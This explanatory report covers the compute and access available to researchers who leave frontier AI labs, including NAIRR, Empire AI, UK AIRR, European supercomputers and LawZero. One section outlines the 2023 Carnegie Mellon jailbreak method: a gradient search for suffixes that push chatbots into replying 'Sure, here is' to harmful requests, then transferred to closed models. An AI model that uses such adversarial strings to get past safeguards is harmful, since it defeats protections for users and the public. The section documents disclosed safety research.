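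In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence. One famous neuron in an old image model, InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in that model's last layer, but with later design improvements and the same size and training data, they can make sense of 99–100% of them. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative signals are counted separately.

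Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. Goodfire followed it in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts used for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

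Open weights let others check the claim within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports Goodfire. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so a complete explanation of what a model is doing would get longer as models grow. Other critics doubted the larger claim. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained.

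Researchers outside Goodfire had reached part of this result earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), first posted in January, showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. An ordinary university group can go further with almost no compute. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), by three researchers at Tel Aviv University, uses the weights to score how strongly a neuron is connected to each word in the vocabulary, without running the model. When a neuron encodes one clear concept, a few words score far above the rest, and the method searches for the combinations of weights that make this pattern strongest.

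Developers have noticed work of this kind. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His interest is a good sign, but it doesn't mean OpenAI has adopted the work.

### A university attack that companies had to block

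A better example of outside work that changed frontier models came from Carnegie Mellon University in July 2023. Andy Zou, a doctoral student there, and three colleagues, including one at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found seemingly meaningless strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests.

The team used open-weight models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their program added a row of exclamation marks to a harmful request, then used the weights to calculate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, as in "Sure, here is". It tried the most promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated the process. The team ran this search on many requests and more than one model at once, and found strings that worked on many requests and more than one model.

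They then pasted the strings into closed models whose weights they had never seen. An attack that combined several strings succeeded on nearly 90% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5, about half with GPT-4 and about 2% with Claude 2. The team warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. Wired reported that the companies blocked those strings but could not prevent such attacks in general.

This work meets the strict test for frontier relevance because developers changed what they offered the public. It required full access to small models but only black-box access to large ones, and university researchers still have that access today.

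### When results don't carry over, and when access ends

The attack also shows how unreliable small models are as substitutes. The team could not have predicted from the open models that their strings would work on GPT-3.5 and mostly fail on Claude 2. Interpretability research has the same problem. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some of them to.

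Good-faith safety tests of closed models often resemble misuse, and Stanford HAI warns that researchers risk losing their accounts for violating company policy. OpenAI tells researchers who lose access to appeal.

Governments can also withdraw access, and much more widely. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone the same day.

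Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all of them already known, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, by which time any academic in the middle of an experiment on it had lost more than two weeks.

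### Whether safety work belongs inside the labs

One argument for safety researchers staying in the labs is that they have access that outsiders lack. An employee can test a model before its release, examine how it learned a behaviour and try to correct it. The retraining of Claude Opus 4.8 is an example, because no outsider could have obtained the early version. An outsider who finds a fault in a released model can only report it and hope that the developer responds.

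The opposing argument is that a company has a stake in what its own researchers find and controls what they publish. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside reviewers have no clear conflict of interest and bring methods that reveal what a developer overlooks. Outsiders who can return to the same version of a model can also repeat its tests, which makes it harder for a developer to report only its best results.

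Both arguments are sound, but outsiders are freest to publish when they have the least access. A professor with an open-weight model can publish anything, though the results may not apply to Claude or GPT. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually depends on the developer's goodwill and may have to accept limits on what they can publish, as METR did with Anthropic. Working at a lab doesn't guarantee access either, as Anthropic's foreign employees found in June.

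The better place to do safety research therefore depends on the question. Someone who invents safety training methods can do most of the work at a university, if a developer is willing to try them. Someone who judges whether the next model is safe to release needs to work at a lab, or at an organisation that labs invite to test it. Outsiders should check a company's public claims, but they will do it badly unless regulators or customers insist on better access for them.

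### What would remain if frontier models became classified

A university researcher would still have every open-weight model already downloaded, along with the benchmarks, the interpretability tools and probably some older commercial models. A secrecy order on American labs would not by itself stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Studies like those of Chen, Cammarata and the Tel Aviv group could continue almost unchanged.

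People without a clearance could no longer test the most advanced models. The Carnegie Mellon team could still have built its attack, but could not have found out whether it worked on those models. Someone inside the project would have to run the test, and might not be allowed to disclose the result. Outsiders would also lose track of how well open models represent the frontier, because Epoch AI and others need to test both open and frontier models to measure the lag between them.

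## The National AI Research Resource

Professors whose campus has too few GPUs can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. NAIRR combines time on publicly funded supercomputers with cloud time, model credits and software that companies donate, and researchers pay nothing. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years.

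A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for academia might, with a strong application, get the equivalent of six H100s running for a year. That is enough for many experiments on training methods and safety, but assuming the headcount used earlier, the average OpenAI researcher had roughly 50 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

### Who can apply, and for what

The NAIRR Pilot is open to US universities, nonprofits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Everyone who uses an allocation must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, and applicants need an institutional email address. A researcher leaving a frontier AI lab for academia would therefore have to secure a university post before applying.

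Applicants don't need a security clearance. Dahan (2026) explains in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* that only a few resources require US citizenship. Foreign researchers who couldn't join a classified project could still use nearly all the others.

In January 2026 the pilot listed five federally supported machines with H100-class chips. Vista in Texas has 608, DeltaAI in Illinois has 456, and smaller systems in San Diego, in Pittsburgh and at Purdue University have a combined 296. The five machines have 1,360 in total, slightly more than the Kempner Institute's cluster has. The list also included about 900 A100s, equivalent to about 300 H100s, along with older GPUs and specialised AI chips from Cerebras, Intel and others.

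Companies also contribute cloud time, tools and access to their models. In January, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud company Voltage Park were offering computing time, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the firms offering models. Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their cloud contributions. Some providers offer "deep partnerships", in which their staff collaborate on selected projects.

The chip counts overstate what NAIRR users can get, because they cover whole machines shared with other researchers. Most of DeltaAI's time goes through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*. A researcher who moves to academia can also apply to ACCESS, and doesn't need an existing grant to do so. The University of Illinois' *DeltaAI* directs requests for fewer than 11,250 H100-hours to the programme's simpler tiers, which release half the hours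 upfront and the other half on request once the researcher has used the first.

### How reviewers judge an application

A full research proposal to NAIRR can be at most three pages long. At least two reviewers assess whether it fits the programme's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is experienced and ready to start, and whether the project needs the amount requested. The focus areas include AI interpretability, security and trust, which would cover much of the safety research that someone leaving a frontier lab might do. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and may reduce the amount or move a project elsewhere.

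Applicants hear back within three months and usually need another one to three weeks to get started. They must use each allocation within 12 months, but they can request supplements and hold several at once. They must also make their results public, which would suit someone who refused a clearance to be free to publish.

Former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic may not want those companies, which both provide resources to NAIRR, to see their plans. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can have their proposals hidden from the other partners, but they then give up company cloud time and model credits. If the application succeeds, NAIRR still publishes the lead researcher's name, university, project title, abstract and allocation.

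The most common mistakes concern arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, criticise a request for 18,000 hours on four-GPU servers because the applicants cited earlier experiments of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours without showing how they calculated the total from these. They praise another team that had measured one training run at about 500 A100-hours, planned 200 runs for four tasks, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi chips.

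In their other good example, the team requested no chips. It wanted $16,000 in credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions on a scientific data portal with a million monthly users. The example gives the monthly cost as $1,335, but the use it describes would cost $1,375.

Researchers who leave frontier labs have more experience with large experiments than almost any other applicant, but they may not be able to prove it, because the measurements that would best support their request probably belong to their former employer. They can use a NAIRR start-up allocation to collect new measurements for a full proposal. They submit a brief project description, get a decision within two weeks, and can use one machine for up to three months.

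An allocation covers only computing. Applicants to the pilot are expected to have other funding for salaries and students, so a researcher who left a frontier lab and relied on federal support would have to win a grant and an allocation in separate competitions.

### Allocations in FLOP

The pilot had served about 400 teams after 18 months and about 900 after 30, so it added some 500 in its latest year. If those 500 shared all the H100s equally, each would get

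1,360 chips × 8,760 hours ÷ 500 projects ≈ 24,000 H100-hours

or fewer than three chips running all year. If NAIRR users in fact get a third of the machines' time, which is only a guess, the share falls to about 8,000 hours, less than one chip. On the other hand, many of the 500 are courses or projects that need little or no GPU time, and they leave more for everyone else.

The largest possible allocation is harder to state because NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests. One generous bound is the one million H100-hours that Voltage Park promised the whole pilot in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). The table converts these amounts to FLOP at 40% of peak speed and compares them with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of 2026's Claude models took.

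| Allocation | H100-hours | FLOP | Allocations needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the simpler ACCESS tiers on DeltaAI | 11,250 | 1.6 × 10²² | about 6,200 |
| Equal share of the pilot's H100s | 24,000 | 3.4 × 10²² | about 2,900 |
| The 50,000-hour request, if all on H100s | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | about 1,400 |
| Voltage Park's entire donation | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | about 70 |
| Every H100 on the list for a year | 11.9 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 6 |

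Even if NSF gave one team exclusive use of all five machines for a year, the team could do only about a sixth of the computation.

The amounts look much better for other work. The 50,000-hour request is slightly larger than Harvard's biggest faculty award, and a professor at a college with no cluster can apply for it. It would cover five training runs of the size the MIT study of algorithmic progress assumed for a notable model in 2023, or more than 60 repeats of the training in Chen and colleagues' ten-fault experiment.

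A researcher who tests finished models might prefer credits. The $16,000 in the example is 16 times the most OpenAI offers through its own access programme, though the median OpenAI researcher would use it up in a week. The credits would not provide closer access to the models.

### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million centre

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The resulting task force's final report, published in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would have paid for computing and other resources, and $55–65 million a year for an organisation to run the programme. Congress has never funded the plan.

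President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI instead directed NSF to start a pilot within 90 days (NSF, 2024). NSF assembled it largely from existing machines. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2022 survey of AI researchers, estimated their combined speed at 3.77 exaFLOPS, roughly that of 5,000 H100s. But Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to retire in October 2024, accounted for 87.5% of it. NAIRR projects had only part of Summit's time, and each had to be large enough to need at least a fifth of the machine.

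CSET also calculated that the computing time NAIRR had allocated by mid-2024 totaled 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of peak, the total falls to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly enough to train Marin's 32-billion-parameter model once.

Excluding Summit, the pilot's original machines were equivalent to about 600 H100s on CSET's scale. New machines such as DeltaAI and Vista have since more than doubled that capacity, but the pilot's federal machines still have well under half the nominal capacity the pilot started with. OpenAI's fleet grew many times larger over the same period.

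The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that Congress ended without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), CRA predicted new difficulties under the Trump administration. Four senators, two from each party, introduced a companion bill the following April (ASME, *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*).

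The House Science Committee approved the new House version by 29 votes to none in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) mentions a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would also put NAIRR into law. Neither the bill nor the draft guarantees any computers, because Congress decides each year how much money a programme gets.

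NSF meanwhile moved ahead without a new law. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations centre, offering a single award of up to $35 million in total over up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* wrongly put the budget at $35 million a year, or $175 million in all. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award in September 2026, in partnership with the Texas centre that runs Horizon, and Bruch confirms the total of $35 million over five years.

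The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations. The centre will build a single website for applications, support and train users, and coordinate the institutions and companies that supply resources. It is not allowed to spend the money to buy or run the computers researchers use, or to choose which computers join the programme. A researcher moving to academia should therefore expect NAIRR to become easier to use before it becomes larger.

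NSF and the Department of Energy pay for chips through other programmes that fund supercomputers, and companies contribute services instead of cash. Some reports also credited NAIRR with an extra $400 million for fiscal 2026, but NSF did not mention that money when it announced the centre that September, and neither did Bruch. The figure is too uncertain to plan around unless NSF or Congress confirms it.

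### What one frontier model a year would take

At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A programme that wanted to complete one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every year would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 8,000 H100s

working on nothing else. That is nearly six times as many as the pilot's five machines have. Horizon would be large enough if it did nothing else, but it serves all of American science, and the pilot did not list it in January 2026. Its operator leads NSF's new national computing facility and expects NAIRR users to draw on that facility for large projects, though they would have to share it.

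If the programme ran experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about 80,000 H100s. These would cost $4.7 billion at the price Texas A&M paid for its GPUs, around $59,000 each. The task force's entire $2.25 billion for resources would have bought about 38,000 at that price, with nothing left for power or staff. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, but frontier runs may also grow.

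For a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the requirement falls to 800 chips for the final run, or 8,000 including the experiments. A national programme on the scale of the task force's plan could supply these by giving one team a large share of its machines. The present pilot couldn't supply them without shutting out most of its users.

### Whether NAIRR closes the gap

NAIRR's supporters mostly want it to widen access to research resources, not to produce a public frontier model. In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that universities and nonprofits need another way to get the data and compute for AI research because only a handful of large companies can now afford them. CSET adds that public compute can support research that companies neglect because it has little commercial value.

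Teaching is the clearest benefit for the money. Michael and Middelkoop give the example of a course in which 150 students each use a GPU for 20 hours on a final project, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. The 50,000 GPU-hours in the model research request could serve more than 16 such courses. Some of those students might later join a leaver's group, where skilled people will be scarce.

The main complaint about NAIRR is that it spreads its compute too thinly. It serves biologists, engineers and teachers as well as people who study language models, and CSET concluded in 2024 that broad access was still limited even though the pooled machines could have trained some large models. A hundred chips for a few months could show whether a promising architecture works, but a researcher given two or three may learn nothing useful.

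NSF could answer this complaint by making a few very large awards each year. At NSF's request, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the agency's computing strategy. According to the summary of their 2026 study, *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, user numbers and hardware costs were both rising faster than public investment. The study urged NSF to concentrate on what researchers and students need most and cannot get from their own institutions.

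This advice is sensible, but people on both sides could cite it. A student whose college has four consumer graphics cards needs one modern GPU, and a Harvard professor needs a thousand for three months. NSF has to decide whose shortage matters more. Its decision could determine whether a researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a university gets only a supplement to the campus cluster or enough compute for experiments no campus could host.

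Critics also doubt that a public resource should depend on companies. A researcher who had planned to use one of the three paused clouds would have had to find another machine. In 2021 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, objected that by paying to use these firms' infrastructure, the proposed NAIRR could strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. Free credits can have a similar effect, since students and researchers get used to one company's tools and may later pay for them.

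The National Academies took the opposite view on partnerships and urged NSF to work more closely with vendors and other federal agencies. Public money alone will not match what companies spend, so refusing donations would leave researchers with less. In the pilot, companies donate their services and universities run most of the listed GPUs, so it is a poor example of a subsidy to cloud firms. The objection would be stronger if Congress funded a full NAIRR and NSF spent the money on renting chips. Khandelwal and colleagues' prices suggest that renting would also be poor value for machines in constant use.

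NAIRR has not closed the gap in total compute between universities and frontier labs. It does narrow the difference between rich and poor universities, which may matter more to a researcher leaving a frontier lab with few academic offers. A researcher who can join a well-equipped university gains less from NAIRR.

### Whether someone who refused a government project could rely on it

The application rules do not penalise researchers for turning down classified work. Reviewers assess the proposal and the team, and most of the resources are open to people who could not get a security clearance. The programme has also survived a change of government. President Trump revoked the order behind the pilot in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan that July recommended building up NAIRR's operations. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science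 Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, and NSF is now turning it into a lasting programme.

The protection for any one researcher is much weaker. Without the CREATE AI Act, no statute requires NSF to continue NAIRR, and NSF has made continued funding for the operations centre depend on the agency's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. NSF also sets the focus areas, so a future administration that disliked outside scrutiny of its AI project could drop "security and trust" from the list without singling anyone out.

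NSF has already withdrawn support from some AI research. Starting in April 2025, it terminated many grants that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that these included grants for work on detecting deepfakes. The terminations applied to grants, not computing allocations, but a researcher leaving a frontier lab would probably need both, and the conditions on federal grants could restrict their work even if they still had access to compute.

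Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against government influence as well as corporate influence when public money pays for their computing. She does not think they should refuse the money. NAIRR's peer review offers some protection, but its allocations last a year at most, so a group that depended on them would need government approval at least once a year to continue its work.

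A classified project would also compete for the same resources. If the government took over OpenAI or Anthropic, it could end their contributions of model credits. If it needed chips urgently, it could claim time on supercomputers that federal agencies own or pay for. A national emergency would give it a strong reason to do so, even if it had no wish to punish the people who had refused to take part.

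A researcher who leaves a frontier lab would be safest at a university that owns enough GPUs for a basic research programme, using NAIRR for occasional larger experiments. Losing a NAIRR allocation would then delay some results, whereas it could stop the research of a professor whose campus has no cluster.

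## State, foreign and nonprofit compute open to a leaver

Researchers who need more compute than their campus and NAIRR provide can turn to a state consortium, a foreign government or a nonprofit institute. Some have far more chips than an American university keeps for its own staff. Isambard-AI in Bristol, for example, has almost six times the compute of Harvard's Kempner cluster. But a typical project gets only a few chips' worth of time, and the rare awards of hundreds of chips go mostly to people applying AI to other sciences.

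The table compares five options: Empire AI, which New York institutions share; the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR); the Swiss supercomputer Alps; JUPITER, a German machine that the European Union (EU) helps fund; and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

| Place | Chips | Cost | Who may use it | Largest known job or award | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
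| Empire AI | 192 H100s and H200s, 288 B200s | $40 million for the newer machine | Faculty at member institutions | 96 GPUs at once per university on the older machine | New York State, the consortium or the user's university |
| UK AIRR | 5,448 GH200s, plus AMD chips at Cambridge | Over £350 million by 2030 | Researchers and firms working in the UK | 1 million GPU-hours over six months | UK government |
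| Alps | Over 10,000 GH200s | About CHF100 million | Mainly Swiss institutions and their partners | 4,096 chips at once, for Apertus | Swiss public funders |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 GH200s | About €500 million, including operation | Researchers in Germany and other participating countries | Varies by call | German and EU funders |
| LawZero | Undisclosed | Up to CAN$300 million for the whole organisation | Its own staff | Decided internally | Its managers, two governments and donors |

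### New York's Empire AI

Empire AI's computers are at the University at Buffalo, and its members include Columbia, Cornell and New York University. The Simons Foundation, a science charity, helped pay for the first machine, Alpha. The second, Beta, went fully online in August 2026 as part of a $500 million programme, and more than 300 projects were already waiting for it, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026).

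Beta's 288 B200s equal about 730 H100s, fewer than the Kempner cluster's 950, though New York's governor called Beta the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country. Beta does link its chips in groups of 72, which suits very large models. With Alpha included, the consortium has about as much compute as the Kempner Institute.

An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one service unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. Each member institution gets 700,000 units a year. In *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, Harrison assumes 35 projects per institution, which gives the average project about 20,000 units a year. That is enough to run 2.3 H100s continuously, and Harrison estimates that the same time on Amazon's cloud would cost about $80,000.

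A newcomer starts with less. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lets an approved project request up to 2,000 units at first, which cost the group $500 after the university's subsidy. On Beta, those units would cover about 60% of the training run for the 7-billion-parameter model in the first section. Applicants must hold full-time posts that allow them to lead research projects. They can request more units during the year, and if they run out, they can still use a low-priority queue where other jobs may interrupt theirs.

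Mount Sinai's *New York State’s Empire AI* warns that the team running the machines can give users only limited support. The schedule has also slipped. The University of Rochester invited proposals for Beta in August 2025 and expected the machine to be running by that December. Gamma, a much larger system, is expected to be fully operational in the first half of 2028, so a researcher moving now should plan around Alpha and Beta.

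Empire AI has one advantage over NAIRR for someone who has refused a federal project. Much of its money comes from New York State, so a federal agency could not simply cancel an allocation, though state politicians could. In July 2026 the governor paused discretionary permits for new hyperscale data centres, but the order exempts Empire AI and other facilities used mainly for research.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

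AIRR combines Isambard-AI, whose GH200 chips each contain a GPU much like an H100, with a machine at the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge machine used to be Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026 UKRI, the UK's public research funder, replaced Dawn with a new AMD machine called Zenith in its rules for AIRR's main entry route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, January 2026) reported that the government had put £36 million into making the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

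Academics pay nothing for AIRR time, but the awards include no money for salaries. They come in several sizes:

- **Gateway:** up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months. This is equivalent to 4.6 GPUs running nonstop.
- **Innovator:** 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, or up to 34 GPUs. The last call listed in the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* closed in January 2026.
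- **AI for Science:** 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours over six months, or up to 228 GPUs, according to a call that Startup Networks reposted. Its priorities include nuclear fusion, materials and medical research.

A researcher who studies training methods or AI safety could apply for the first two but would have trouble fitting the third.

The Gateway route suits a newcomer. Staff sort applications into three tiers and award time partly by lottery, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. But reviewers ask how each project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. A study of deception in American chatbots is not an obvious match, although UKRI's suggested topics include resistance to attacks and responsible AI.

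The government commissioned London Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate AIRR's set-up and first phase. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. In the evaluation's user survey, the vast majority said AIRR's benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services.

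These results are encouraging, but they come from people who had already received time and were likely to approve of the programme. Their answers cannot show how many good projects got no time, or what users would have achieved on other machines. More important for a new arrival, the evaluation found that AIRR could meet demand during the period studied, but that further allocations, especially to start-ups backed by a government venture fund, were beginning to strain its capacity.

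A study by Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated that UK users need 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure is hard to believe. Even 33 billion hours would require 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than a fifth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Technopolis also found that national programmes meet about 15% of UK demand, yet Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million hours a year, or about 0.1% of the estimated demand. Demand is probably growing, but these estimates are a poor guide to how fast.

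The UK government has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and to spend an extra £1 billion on it. If the starting point is Isambard-AI, a twentyfold expansion would give AIRR about 109,000 H100-equivalents, a sixteenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The extra money is less than £10,000 for each added H100-equivalent. New York paid about $55,000 per H100-equivalent for Beta, so the promise depends on compute becoming several times cheaper. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026.

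### Alps and JUPITER

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has about twice as many chips as Isambard-AI. The final run for the language model Apertus used up to 4,096 of them at once, which is the best evidence that a public centre can set aside a large block of a shared machine for one model. But the centre was a partner in that project, and a newly arrived professor would be more likely to join a similar project than to get that many chips for their own. Alps also runs other work, including Switzerland's weather forecasts.

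JUPITER is more than twice as large again. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months if it did nothing else, so Europe already has a public machine big enough for a frontier-scale final training run. Experiments would take another three years if they used as much compute relative to the final run as OpenAI's did in 2024. But JUPITER serves scientists from many fields. Germany shares JUPITER's time with EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, which also awards time on machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Researchers compete for that time in separate calls, and a group that wins a large award has no guarantee of another.

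### What one team could hold for three months

There are about 2,190 hours in three months, so Isambard-AI's maximum output over that time is

5,448 chips × 2,190 hours ≈ 11.9 million GPU-hours

If maintenance and gaps between jobs take up 10%, about 10.7 million chip-hours are left. A hundred projects with equal shares would get 107,000 chip-hours each, equivalent to 49 chips running nonstop for three months. Actual awards vary widely in size. The table shows what one team could use in three months, assuming it spreads a six-month award evenly and its chips run at 40% of peak speed.

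| Award | GPU-hours in three months | GPUs running nonstop | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Empire AI, an average project's whole year of units spent on Beta | 10,000 | 4.6, equal to about 12 H100s | 3.6 × 10²² |
| AIRR Innovator, maximum | 75,000 | 34 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| AIRR AI for Science, maximum | 500,000 | 228 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| All of Isambard-AI, without downtime | 11.9 million | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

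With a Gateway award, a team could train the 7-billion-parameter model twice but would have little left for trials. Three months of the largest Innovator award provide slightly more compute than the earlier example of 100 H100s for 30 days, which is enough to compare training methods across a useful range of model sizes. The largest AI for Science award comes close to the 290 H100-equivalents of an average OpenAI researcher, but a whole team has to share it, and it lasts six months.

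These totals assume that the team can use every hour, but a job that needs 128 chips at once has to wait until that many are free. Empire AI caps each university at 96 of Alpha's GPUs at a time, so such a job could not run there. When Alpha was new, most jobs used a single eight-GPU server, and the consortium halved the number of servers it reserved for each week's priority institution, according to Empire AI's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*. A schedule that works well for many small jobs can delay large ones.

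A team using Gateway will probably have to get its software working without help. If that takes a month, the team loses a third of its time, and it can extend the project only in exceptional circumstances. Operators must also serve users with very different needs. The University of Cambridge designed Zenith for both simulation and AI, and physicists and language-model researchers rarely want the same software or job lengths.

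### LawZero and the nonprofit option

A nonprofit institute can avoid many of these problems because one organisation controls the chips, chooses the projects and can hire engineers to support them. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo, has worked this way for years. LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is newer and more focused on safety. It developed inside Mila, the AI institute he founded in Quebec.

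LawZero plans to build Scientist AI, which *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes as a system with neither memory nor goals. Unlike the task-pursuing agents most companies are developing, it would explain and predict without acting on its own. It could also supervise other companies' agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero therefore can't rely on small models forever, although its budget is far below a frontier lab's.

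In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to CAN$300 million, or about US$216 million (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). LawZero will use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing infrastructure in Canada through two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

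A recent lease gives a rough idea of how much compute this could buy. The Datatech Times' *Alpha Compute signs $81.7m GPU lease for Missouri B300 cluster* (2026) describes a four-year deal for 592 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which works out at $138,000 per chip. Suppose LawZero spends half its new money on similar terms:

$108 million ÷ $138,000 ≈ 780 B300s for four years

These would equal about 1,800 H100s, or roughly twice the Kempner cluster. The other half of the money would pay for 90 people over the same period if each cost $300,000 a year. They would average 20 H100-equivalents each, about four times the average Kempner user's share and a fourteenth of the average OpenAI researcher's.

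Over four years at 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less than one 10²⁶ FLOP run requires, but nearly enough to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model and spend nine times as much compute on experiments. LawZero could therefore test its ideas on a serious model, though probably only one. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed split, and "up to" means the total could be smaller.

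LawZero offers a researcher leaving a frontier lab more compute and engineering help than most universities, and no teaching, but the researcher would have to work on LawZero's agenda. A professor with an idea for a new optimiser unrelated to Scientist AI would be better off on a campus. LawZero is also less independent than its nonprofit status suggests. It had raised only a little over US$35 million by August 2025, so most of its money may soon come from two governments, though it says its nonprofit structure protects it from market and government pressure.

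### Chips and credits from companies

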